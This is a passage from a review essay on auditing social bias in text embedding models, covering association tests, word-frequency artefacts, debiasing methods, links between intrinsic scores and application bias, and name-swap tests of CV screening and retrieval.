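The same problem also appeared in commercial products. *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, from 2024, compared nine models on several dozen occupations, using two word pairs, "woman"/"man" and "girl"/"boy". In Cohere's model at the time, "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" were closer to "man" than to "woman" but closer to "girl" than to "boy". Both pairs are reasonable choices, yet two auditors who each tested a different pair would have reported opposite results for these occupations.

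The paper also ranks the models by the size of their gaps. Amazon's model had a gap of about 0.15 for "secretary", its most female occupation, and AI21's had about 0.035 for "nurse", so the paper describes Amazon's as more sharply biased. It may be, but the raw gaps alone can't establish that. Meta's Llama 2 placed every occupation on the list closer to the female words, including "construction worker". This is probably because its vectors for "woman" and "girl" were closer to most words, rather than because it had learned to associate every job with women. Testing a few control words like "table" or "Tuesday" would have shown whether that was so.

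### Word frequency and vector length

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) analysed the association test mathematically, starting with the simplest case, in which each list contains one word. The standard deviation is then exactly half the gap, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, whatever the words. With "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes, "door" came out as more male than "curtain", but with "woman" and "man" it came out as more female. The effect size was 2 in both tests.

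They describe these results as highly significant, with a p-value of 0, but that value is an artefact of the permutation formula. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. The door and curtain example is a good reason not to trust very short lists, but it doesn't discredit the original results for flowers or names. Those tests used lists of at least six words, where the score is not forced to its maximum.

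Their other objection applies to word lists of any length. In word2vec and GloVe, the length of a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs. Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. Suppose the vector for "door" has length 1, and the sum is 0.6 with both a male word and a female word. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that, under some idealised conditions, equal sums mean that the training text links "door" equally to both words. But if the male word's vector has length 2 and the female word's has length 3, the cosines are 0.3 and 0.2, and "door" appears to lean male. The test treats neutral words as neutral only if the male and female words are equally common.

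Ethayarajh and colleagues thought this mattered little in practice for gender, because pairs like "man" and "woman" occur about equally often in most text. Later counts from the 2021 English Wikipedia don't support that premise. "Man" appears about 444,000 times and "woman" about 237,000, while "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

Those counts come from Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*. They put all the words of Wikipedia in random order and trained word2vec and GloVe on the result, using five different shuffles. Shuffled text contains no stereotypes, since "nurse" is no more likely to appear near "she" than any other equally common word is. Common words still leaned male, and with GloVe, rare words leaned female. For words with about 10,000 or more occurrences,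 the male lean was large relative to its spread. Only about 12,000 of the 222,144 words in the vocabulary are that common, but they are the ones an auditor is likely to put on a list.

Valentini and colleagues suggest counting instead. Their preferred score for a word x is

log [P(x | female words nearby) ÷ P(x | male words nearby)]

which compares how often x occurs near female words and near male words, as a share of everything that occurs there. The total number of "he"s and "she"s cancels out. In the shuffled text this score leaned slightly male but showed no clear dependence on frequency. It has a weakness that Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed, though. People write "male nurse" far more often than "female nurse", because they mention what surprises them, so a simple count can make nursing look like a man's job. And it is a score for a body of text. Someone auditing a finished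 model usually doesn't have the text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a way to compare bias in the vectors with bias in the training text. Their score multiplies a word's vector by the gender direction without first dividing by the vector's length, and for word2vec they could calculate what the score would be if the vectors reproduced the training text perfectly. For 200 neutral words, the average lean was about the same in the vectors (0.119) as in the text (0.125). For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, and the female lean of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047. This is one of the few results that separate the bias a model adds from the bias already in its training text. The comparison relies on word2vec being, in effect, a compressed table of which words occur together. Transformer embedding models aren't built that way, so nobody can look up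 the corresponding value in their training text.

### An audit of six models in 2026

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), a paper for an October 2026 workshop on recommendation software in recruitment, tries to make this kind of measurement more statistically rigorous. Yadav works for the staffing company Randstad but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, using public data. The paper examines six models from two multilingual families, LaBSE and E5, that predate 2025. LaBSE and E5-Base are unmodified, and the other four are versions of E5 with further training. Two of those four learned to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant to each other. The other two learned by distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate the output of another.

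Yadav used two datasets. One was Bias-in-Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues used to study occupation guessing. It labels each biography with one of 28 professions and as male or female, and its test portion has 99,000 biographies. For each profession, Yadav computed the average cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's. Yadav treated a high average as a sign of low bias, reasoning that the model then represents men and women in the same job similarly.

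StereoSet is a crowdsourced set of sentences about professions, race, gender and religion. Each item has a context and three completions: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. Yadav's score is the average similarity between the context and the stereotyped completion, minus the average for the contradicting one. A positive score means the model places stereotyped completions closer to their contexts, on average, than contradicting ones.

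The most useful part of the paper may be a mistake that Yadav made and corrected. An early version of the analysis compared two models by treating every pair of biographies as a separate observation, and it gave a p-value of practically 0 for a difference in average similarity of 0.0046. But pairs that share a biography are not independent. Ten men and ten women make 100 pairs from only 20 biographies, and one odd biography affects ten of them. The dataset covered 99,000 people, yet the largest profession had up to 290 million pairs, and counting that many pairs as separate observations makes almost any difference look statistically significant.

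The corrected analysis treats each profession as one observation. It compares two models across the 28 professions with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the increases and decreases balance out. Yadav estimated the uncertainty within each profession by resampling whole biographies instead of pairs. This is quick because the average similarity over all pairs equals the dot product of the average male vector and the average female vector.

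| Model | Male–female similarity | Change from E5-Base | StereoSet: profession | StereoSet: gender | StereoSet: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.383 | – | 0.0037 | 0.0017 | 0.0060* |
| E5-Base | 0.776 | – | 0.0018 | −0.0017 | 0.0094* |
| E5-Base, classification | 0.764 | −0.012 | −0.0002 | 0.0142 | 0.0135 |
| E5-Base, distilled | 0.599 | −0.177 | 0.0129* | 0.0132* | −0.0004 |
| E5-Large, classification | 0.719 | −0.057 | −0.0015 | 0.0064 | 0.0127 |
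| E5-Large, distilled | 0.585 | −0.191 | 0.0066* | 0.0025 | 0.0073* |

An asterisk marks a StereoSet score that differs from zero at the 5% level. The change for the distilled E5-Base, −0.1765 before rounding, has a 95% interval from −0.187 to −0.167. Its p-value, about 7 in a billion, is the smallest possible with 28 professions, so similarity fell in every one. The change for the classification version of E5-Base could easily be noise (p = 0.218). Yadav had no untrained E5-Large for comparison, so the changes for the two large models combine the effects of training and size.

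Yadav concludes that distillation significantly increases measured bias, and advises recruiters' engineers accordingly. If this is right, it matters for other models too, including EmbeddingGemma 2, which also learned partly by distillation.

The paper also reports a check that undermines its main result. In many models, all the vectors share a large common component, which raises every cosine. Mean-centring removes this component by subtracting the average vector from each one. When Yadav mean-centred the vectors, or removed the strongest few directions of variation, the difference between the distilled model and the original became unstable and in some cases reversed. Yadav says the Bias-in-Bios result is not conclusive alone and relies on StereoSet to support it, but states the result more firmly in the abstract and conclusion than this instability justifies.

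The StereoSet results only weakly support Yadav's account. The significance tests compare each model's score with zero, not with the original model's score, so they don't directly test whether distillation changed anything. The profession scores fit the account, but the others mostly don't. For race, the distilled E5-Base lost the stereotyped preference that the original had. For gender, the classification version scored slightly higher than the distilled one (0.0142 against 0.0132), but only the distilled model's score is significant, presumably because the classification version's similarities vary more. With 24 tests at the 5% level, about one would come out significant by chance even if no model had any preference. After a correction for this, the strongest result, for professions in the distilled E5-Base (p = 0.0004), would still be significant, but the one for the distilled E5-Large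 (p = 0.016) would not.

### Similarity without a baseline

The trouble with the Bias-in-Bios measure is that it contains no comparison. It records how similar men's biographies are to women's, but not how similar men's are to other men's. Some invented numbers show why this matters:

| Model | Man–woman similarity | Man–man and woman–woman similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
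| Spread out | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Separated by gender | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

In the spread-out model, all biographies are farther apart, regardless of gender. Men's and women's biographies are no more distinct from each other than before, yet Yadav's measure falls by 0.18, which indicates a large increase in bias. In the third model, men's biographies are grouped more tightly together, and so are women's. This is much closer to what people mean by gender bias, but the measure doesn't change.

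Distillation could plausibly spread vectors out in this way. Yadav's example of a distillation formula, MarginMSE, trains a model to reproduce the difference between the scores of a relevant and an irrelevant text. If the model being imitated scores them 0.85 and 0.75, a student model that scores them 0.65 and 0.55 reproduces the difference exactly. The formula therefore allows all similarities to fall together. This is a guess about what happened in these models, but it would explain both the fall in all 28 professions and its instability after centring. Yadav suggests instead that imitation compresses and preserves subtle demographic patterns. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

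Adding the missing baseline would take little extra computation. Yadav's method already computes the average male vector and the average female vector for each profession, and the dot product of each with itself gives the average same-gender similarity. This average includes each biography's match with itself, which hardly matters in large groups. Any remaining gap could still reflect differences other than gender. Male and female doctors tend towards different specialities, for instance, and a model should place a paediatrician's biography some distance from a surgeon's. To find out how much of the gap comes from gender itself, an auditor would have to hold the rest of the biography fixed.

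## Whether a low bias score means an unbiased application

An embedding model that scores 0.1 on an association test, where its predecessor scored 1.4, may still encode the stereotype in its vectors, and a search engine built on it may still treat women and men differently. Researchers have tested whether a low score rules out either problem, mostly on models from before 2023, and found that in general it does not.

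### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who measured a word's gender lean along a direction g, also proposed deleting it. For every word that ought to be neutral, their program finds the part of the vector that lies along g and subtracts it:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

where g has length 1. The new vector is at right angles to g, so the word's lean is exactly zero, and DirectBias, their score for a whole model, is zero too. Their program also makes every neutral word equally close to both members of pairs like "he" and "she".

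The subtraction leaves the rest of the vector alone. Here are three invented vectors in which the first number is the gender lean:

| Word | Before | After | Similarity to "nurse" before | Similarity to "nurse" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 8, 1) | (0, 8, 1) | – | – |
| receptionist | (2, 7, 2) | (0, 7, 2) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| captain | (−2, 1, 8) | (0, 1, 8) | 0.17 | 0.25 |

None of the words leans either way afterwards, but "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and a long way from "captain".

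Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked whether real vectors behave like this. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased vectors and those of GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that collects gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop it. For each set, they ranked tens of thousands of supposedly neutral words by their original lean towards "he" or "she". Then they tried to recover that lean from the debiased vectors in three ways:

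- A clustering program with no information about gender sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups, purely by closeness.
- A classifier learned which way 1,000 words had leaned, then guessed for 4,000 others.
- For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated that with the word's own original lean.

| Test | Gender direction removed: before, after | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe, debiased |
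|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses correctly | 98.25%, 88.88% | 98.65%, 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' lean | 0.741, 0.686 | 0.773, 0.736 |

Guessing would get about half the words right in the first two tests, so most of the information survived. Even the association test found bias if the auditor chose different words. The vectors without a gender direction still linked men with mathematics and women with the arts (p = 0.00016) when the test used men's and women's first names instead of words like "he" and "girl".

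I would not read these figures as the amount of prejudice left over, though.

The tested words are those that lean most strongly male or female, and the most female ones include "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose link with women isn't a stereotype. Recovering a word's lean also requires a program designed to find it. But a program trained on past hiring decisions uses any cue that helps predict them, and Gonen and Goldberg worry that a CV classifier could learn to favour men from such cues even if the CVs contained no gendered words.

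Something similar happens with newer models that embed photographs. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examines a debiasing method that replaces 100 of an embedding's 512 numbers, choosing those most informative about a person's race, gender or age. A simple classifier could still predict these attributes almost as well as before. Training assigns no meaning to individual numbers, so there was little reason to expect the information about an attribute to be confined to 100 of them.

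A model's bias score can even fall on one measure while rising on another. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tested older language models, including BERT, on stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Their probability measure is how often a model assigns a stereotype a higher probability in a sentence about, say, a pansexual person than in the same sentence about a straight person. Their inference measure is how often a model more readily infers "Sarah lacks moral fiber" from "Sarah is pansexual" than from "Sarah is straight". The ideal score on both is 50. After extra training on news about the community, one version of BERT improved from 70.7 to 58.5 on the probability measure but worsened from 63.2 to 79.5 on the inference measure. Across models, scores on one measure accounted for at most a third of the variation in the other.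 The inference measure isn't clearly better, because its results depended heavily on how the team turned the model's outputs into a score.

### Comparing scores with what applications do

An application measure compares how well a finished system works for different groups. For a hate speech filter, the gap between groups may be in recall, the share of hateful tweets it catches, or in precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful.

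In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether the Word Embedding Association Test predicts such gaps. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors (fastText also uses fragments of words), then deliberately made them more or less biased, either by deleting up to 5% of the training data or by moving words closer together and further apart. They avoided removing a gender direction because, given Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected that to change the score without changing the application. After each change, they recomputed the association score, retrained the application and measured its gaps in precision and recall.

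The applications were a hate speech filter, in English and Spanish, and an English program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the program should link "he" to the physician, and it should do equally well when the pronoun is "she". The Spanish tests covered bias against migrants as well as gender bias. There were 32 experiments, one for each combination of embedding method, association test and application measure, and they used hundreds of trained models.

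No relationship held across them. The clearest was in the pronoun program, which showed a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. For English hate speech, score and recall were positively correlated when the team had moved the vectors and negatively correlated when they had changed the training data. Neither kind of bias in Spanish showed an overall positive correlation. Even before the team made any changes, the choice of embedding method could reverse the application's bias. The English filter's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

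Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the two kinds of measure had mostly tested different biases. One of the association tests asked whether the vectors link men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the pronoun test is about physicians and secretaries. They therefore took the word lists for the association test from the application's own test data, and repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings, more than twice as many data points as before. The rank correlations were:

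| Application measure | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The reply succeeds for pronouns because the pronoun test depends almost entirely on which job goes with which pronoun, and the association score measures nearly the same thing. For hate speech, matching the lists made little difference. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet that contains a hateful word is not necessarily hate speech, so the filter has to rely on more than the associations of single words.

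Even the high correlations should be discounted somewhat, because Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists, with similar words added, to make the embeddings more or less biased. They therefore moved the same occupation words that the pronoun test later used. With the original lists, they moved words for school subjects and careers instead, which may have left the pronoun program's bias largely unchanged and so given the score little to predict. The result shows that the score can track deliberate changes to one embedding, but it is weaker evidence that the score can rank models from different companies.

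Even when an association score correlates strongly with bias in an application, a score of 0 doesn't show that the application is unbiased. In Katô and Miyao's pronoun experiment, an embedding with an association score of 0 still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They advise against using the association score in place of the application test, even in the setting where the score works best.

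### When developers train the model further

Developers often adapt a general model to their own task, as ManpowerGroup did with past hiring outcomes. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether removing bias before this extra training still helps afterward. They subtracted varying amounts of a gender component from the word vectors of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, then trained it to guess occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed.

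The subtraction lowered the original model's bias score but barely affected the finished classifier. However much the researchers subtracted, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". They then replaced the model's learned weights with random ones before the extra training. The resulting classifier's gender gaps across the 28 occupations still had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. Random weights can't carry a stereotype from earlier training, so the biographies are the likely source.

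The original model can still matter. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the ordinary RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Deleting every identity term from the task's training data hardly changed RoBERTa's pattern of bias, but it did change the pattern in a model with random starting weights. Steed and colleagues think RoBERTa had already learned the association from the web. Rebalancing the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" also did little to reduce bias.

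Some early fixes do last. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports success with training a model to be less biased on one task before training it on another. This changes how the model handles whole texts, which may be why it lasts better than a subtraction from word vectors.

Some applications involve no further training. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applies the same measure to a language model before and after developers adapt it with written instructions, and finds that its biases can carry over. Instructions don't change the model's weights, so they don't overwrite what it learned earlier. Many search systems likewise use an embedding model as supplied. Steed and colleagues' result is a poor guide to these systems, because a bias in the vectors directly affects the ranking, as would a genuine fix.

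### Tests on modern text embedding models

Few studies compare association scores with application measures on modern text embedding models. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, which studies chatbots that fetch a document before answering. They asked questions such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" and recorded whether the top document was about a woman or a man and whether the answer named a woman or a man. They scored both the documents and the answers from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women). The embedding model GTE-base scored −0.25, and the answers from a system combining it with the language model Llama 405B scored −0.64.

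The team then trained the embedding model further to produce 120 versions with different leanings, half for gender and half for politics, and connected 20 from each half to six language models. The answers shifted towards women roughly linearly as the search results did. But the answers from Llama 405B were balanced only when the embedding model scored 0.32, meaning it favoured documents about women. With a neutral embedding model, the answers leaned towards men because the language model itself did.

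For political questions, where positive scores are conservative, the embedding model had to score 0.04 to balance Llama 405B, 0.53 to balance Mistral and −0.22 to balance Gemma 27B. No single embedding model could give unbiased results with all three, which is a serious problem for any certificate that covers only the embedding model.

However, Kim and colleagues score the embedding model by counting what a search returns. This measures how one component behaves in the application, so its close relation to the final answers isn't evidence about scores computed from the vectors. They also found that editing vectors can make search results less relevant. When they shifted queries along the vector for "female" instead of retraining the model, a measure of whether the top result was relevant fell from 0.526 to 0.419 or lower. This may be because some of the components that carry gender in such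 models also match the terms of a query to those of a document, as Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) describe in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*.

Other recent work computes association scores without establishing what they predict. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) reports an analysis, which it calls preliminary, that finds significant links between gender and occupation in job-matching models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies the association test to two embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, to corroborate its findings about how language models behave in recruitment. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model with a lower score would behave better. Yadav didn't measure any rankings either, and names doing so as the next step. In an exploratory analysis in the same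 paper, one model adapted to occupations scored best of all the models on StereoSet and worst on Bias-in-Bios, which hints at why measuring rankings matters. Yadav warns against treating this result as established, because the analysis didn't use the corrected statistics.

### What association scores are still good for

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend association scores for studying the associations in human texts. The scores can also help trace where a model's associations came from. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) does this for models that embed images and text, and finds that the choice of training data predicts the score. The "performance" in its title means accuracy on standard tasks, not equal treatment of groups.

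A developer who wants to use a bias score in place of an application measure has to show that this works for the particular model, word list and task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that this may take as much work as testing the application directly. Direct testing doesn't give one agreed result either. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tools that examine the output of language models and finds that the tools disagree about which models are more biased.

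Association scores are quick to compute, so they can still help an auditor decide what to test. An auditor who can run only 50 job searches could use 35 for the occupations with the strongest gender associations and 15 for occupations chosen at random from the rest. The random searches keep the audit from depending entirely on the scores. If these searches reveal gaps as large as the others, the scores were a poor guide for that system.

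## Tests that change only a name or a group word

In a swap test, the auditor changes only a name or a group word in a text and records how the model's scores change. This requires only black-box access and suitable texts, which can be whole CVs. If two CVs differ only in the name and get different scores, the name caused the difference.

### An experiment on employers

Economists used the method on people long before anyone applied it to embedding models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious CVs to employers who had placed more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They adapted the CVs from real ones and randomly gave each a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a Black-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and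 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience.

The economists looked for first names that were far more common in one group on Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were statistically Black names that many people didn't recognise as such. They also considered whether employers might be reacting to social class instead of race. If so, names typical of better-educated mothers should have brought more callbacks than other names in the same group. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups (Black and White, male and female), but with only eight or nine names in each, none of the four correlations was statistically significant. This is evidence against the class explanation but doesn't rule it out.

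Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't send an employer the same CV twice under two names, so they had to compare averages over thousands of CVs. An auditor of software can have the model score both versions, which leaves almost no doubt that the edit changed the score. To conclude that the software treats a group unfairly, the auditor needs three further premises: that the edit changes nothing except the group the name suggests, that the texts resemble those the software normally handles, and that the change in score affects what happens to someone. The original experiment had little trouble with the last two, because employers were making real decisions about realistic CVs, but tests of embedding models often have trouble with them.

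### What else changes with a name

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is an influential early test of embedding models. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put each first name from a set at the top of every CV, always with the surname Williams. Three embedding models, all since superseded, scored the CVs against the job descriptions. For each job, Wilson and Caliskan selected the top 10% of CVs and checked whether the groups being compared, which had equal shares of the pool, also had equal shares of the selection. Each comparison involved 27 tests, one for each pairing of model and occupation. The table gives the share of tests with a statistically significant difference in each direction.

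| Names compared | First group selected more | Second group selected more |
|---|---|---|
| White, Black | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Male, female | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White male, Black male | 100% | 0% |
| White female, Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black female, Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White male, White female | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White, Black (equally common names) | 22.2% | 51.9% |

The 85.1% is a share of tests, not of applicants, and a test can be significant even when the gap is small. No whole number of tests out of 27 gives 8.6%, so some of these percentages must rest on a different count. Each CV was in the pool 80 times under different names. For the 99 accounting vacancies, the top 10% comes to about 105,000 selected copies. If the test pooled these copies and treated them as independent, even a split of 50.3% to 49.7% would have been significant. Yadav's first analysis had the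 same weakness because it counted every pair of biographies as a separate observation.

The last row of the table is the most important. Wilson and Caliskan's main experiment used White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large body of web text, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they used White names about as common as the Black ones, the result reversed.

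Which version is right depends on the question. If White applicants tend to have more common names, the first set may better predict how real applicants would fare. The second comes closer to isolating race, but the matching is rough because it is based on counts of letter strings, not people. "May" occurs 281 million times in the text, more often than "John", presumably because it is also a month and a verb. Some matched names are also places, such as "Virginia" among the White names and "Kenya" among the Black names. Full names with the fixed surname also differ greatly in frequency. "John Williams" occurs 643,330 times, no doubt partly because of the composer, while "Mohammad Williams" occurs three times. The two sets also contain different White names, which may differ in more than frequency. So the reversal shows that the choice of names can determine which group appears disadvantaged,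 but it doesn't prove that frequency is the reason.

The direction of bias may also change as models change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a name-swap test of thirteen chat models that screened CVs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, was the only one that favoured White names and the only one that favoured men. Claude 3 Haiku accepted women 5.8 percentage points more often than men. Chat models work differently from embedding models, but these results are a reason not to assume that Wilson and Caliskan's findings hold for current embedding models.

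### Comparing a swap with other edits

Even replacing a name with another from the same group can change a score. If a CV's score changes when "Emily" becomes "Lakisha", an auditor should compare that change with the change when "Emily" becomes "Anne".

Manchanda and Shivaswamy made a comparison close to this one. They made 20 versions of each of many film and book summaries by replacing the names, then measured how similar the versions were. If names had no effect on a model's embeddings, the similarity would be 1. When they changed the names of both people and countries in the film summaries, the averages for 19 models ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. Some of that drop is appropriate, since a story set in France differs from one set in Japan. So they also changed only the people's names, in book summaries that mentioned no places. For one widely used model, all-mpnet-base-v2, the average similarity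 was 0.80 with names from around the world, 0.84 with only Spanish or only French names, and 0.82 with only Indian names. More than three-quarters of the drop therefore remained when all the names came from one country. The lists mix men's and women's names, so gender may account for part of the remaining drop.

The team also wrote 50 sets of paragraphs to test whether names could outweigh meaning. In a simple example of the idea, Alejandro feeds an injured bird in one text, Jelani does the same in slightly different words in a second, and Alejandro eats the bird in a third. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the two stories about feeding the bird a similarity of 0.741, and the two Alejandro stories 0.808. Across the 50 sets, 18 of the 19 models scored the pair with the same meaning above the pair with the same names less than half the time. These texts were meant to be difficult, so they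 don't show how often names mislead a search in practice.

A recruiter's search scores a CV by how close its vector is to the vacancy's vector. A similarity of 0.8 between two versions of a CV therefore doesn't mean that changing the name would lower its score by 0.2. The name can move the CV's vector a long way in a direction unrelated to the vacancy without changing the score much.

In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) used ColBERTv2, a search model from before 2025, to score one-sentence professional profiles against queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" Kong then compared the effects of name swaps and other edits on the scores. The last column gives the average change in score, ignoring its direction, as a share of the average of the two scores.

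| Edit | Example | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| One name to another | Emily, Lakisha | 0.114 |
| Name to an invented string | Emily, Zephyrox | 0.137 |
| Institution | Harvard, Stanford | 0.047 |
| Adjective | dedicated, committed | 0.034 |
| Number | ten, fifteen | 0.015 |

Changing a name moved the score over seven times as much as changing a number, such as the years of experience in a profile. That is a flaw in software that ranks professionals, whoever it affects. But replacing a name with "Zephyrox", a word Kong made up, moved the score slightly more than replacing it with another person's name. The model is unlikely to have learned a racial stereotype about an invented word, so a large change after a name swap is not enough to show that the model is responding to race.

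The comparison doesn't show that the model is free of racial bias either, because it measures the average size of the score changes and not their direction. Suppose every swap between a White name and a Black name changes the score by 11%. The average size is 11% whether the Black name always scores lower or does so only half the time, though Black applicants are disadvantaged on average only in the first case. The invented strings also remove a recognisable name altogether, while the name swaps replace it with another. Kong used only five pairs for each kind of edit, and all five invented strings replaced "Emily".

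In a larger part of the study, pairs of names that differed in gender changed the score 1.21 times as much as pairs of the same gender. For race the ratio was 1.09, which could be noise (p = 0.10). Most of the response to names therefore also occurs when both names come from the same group. Spelling makes the results harder to interpret, too. The software split 16 of the 18 Black names into several pieces, compared with 8 of the 18 White names, so a swap between the groups often changes how many tokens the model processes.

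### Tracing a changed score to the words of a query

Kong's main contribution is a way to see which parts of a query account for a changed score. It relies on an unusual feature of ColBERTv2. Most embedding models produce one vector for a whole text, but ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for each token. For each token in the query, the software finds the most similar token in the document, and it then adds up these best matches:

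S(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector for token i of the query, and dⱼ is the vector for token j of the document. Because the score is a sum with one term per query token, so is the difference between two documents' scores.

In Kong's example, the query is "Who is an experienced doctor?" and the profile begins "Neha has over ten years of experience". The profile scores 2.474. With "Jasmine" instead of "Neha", it scores 2.724. The Neha version is 0.250 lower overall, but its term for "doctor" is 0.011 higher and its term for "who" is 0.030 lower. The total does not show that these terms moved in opposite directions.

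Across the study's main set of tests, the terms for "who", "is", "an" and the question mark changed 1.44 times as much, on average, as those for "experienced" and the profession. Kong's checks don't support reading this as a sign of bias, even though "who" carries no information about qualifications. The ratio was only 1.14 when the comparison was with the profession alone. In the smaller comparison of different edits, the ratio was 1.39 for names and 1.59 for invented strings, so the pattern isn't specific to names of real people.

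The breakdown is exact, but it only shows where a change occurs, not why. ColBERTv2 computes each token's vector in the context of the whole profile, so a new name can also alter the vectors for "experience" and "organizations". In a subset that Kong examined, the name itself was the best match for the query's grammatical words less than 1% of the time. Models that produce a single vector per text don't allow this breakdown, though some also respond to names. In a smaller set of tests, the relative change was 0.054 for Contriever and 0.100 for DPR, both single-vector models.

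Kong ran 55,440 swaps, one for each combination of 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 profile templates. As the paper states, these are not independent samples. They all draw on the same 60 first names, so adding a 34th profession would add 1,680 swaps without testing any new names.

The paper also documents two programming errors in an earlier version. To change "ten" to "fifteen", the program replaced those letters wherever they occurred, which turned "extensive" into "exfifteensive" in 80 of 120 tests. The program also left out the model's final layer. Restoring it raised the average relative change in the main tests from 0.030 to 0.097. It also lowered the ratio of the response in the query's grammatical words to the response in its other words. This ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.39 for name swaps and from 1.67 to 1.59 for invented strings, so names no longer had the higher ratio.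 The corrected program still formats its inputs differently from the official ColBERTv2 software, so its figures apply to Kong's set-up and may not hold for a working search engine.

### Whether the texts resemble real ones

Most swap tests use templates, which are sentences with a gap for a name. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) checked whether the wording of the rest of the sentence affects the results. They reworded published templates while keeping the meaning, for instance changing "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They then repeated the tests on RoBERTa, with further training for three of the four tasks.

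In the first task, rating how positive a sentence is, 13 of the 40 rewordings changed the result. A significant difference in favour of men disappeared in nine cases, appeared in three and reversed in one. Another task measured the share of positive traits that the model linked more strongly with men than with women. The figure was 22% with "is" in the template, 67% with "was" and 6% with "can be described as". *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which covers fewer tasks but more models, reports findings consistent with these. Neither paper tests search with embeddings, but both give auditors good reason to try several wordings before trusting a result.

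CV length also affects the results. Wilson and Caliskan repeated their experiment with CVs that contained only a name and a job title. Black names came out ahead in 33.3% of tests, up from 8.6%, and female names in 33.3%, up from 11.1%. A name makes up a large part of a two-line CV, so its greater influence is unsurprising, but the balance between the groups also shifted. Results from one-sentence profiles, like most of Kong's, may therefore be a poor guide to full CVs. Kong's profiles also don't mention a profession, so the model has little except the name and some general praise to compare with the word "doctor".

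Real CVs also contain many signs of group membership that a name swap doesn't change. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's CVs more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often used words like "repaired" and "competed", so putting a woman's name on a man's CV produces a text that few women would have written.

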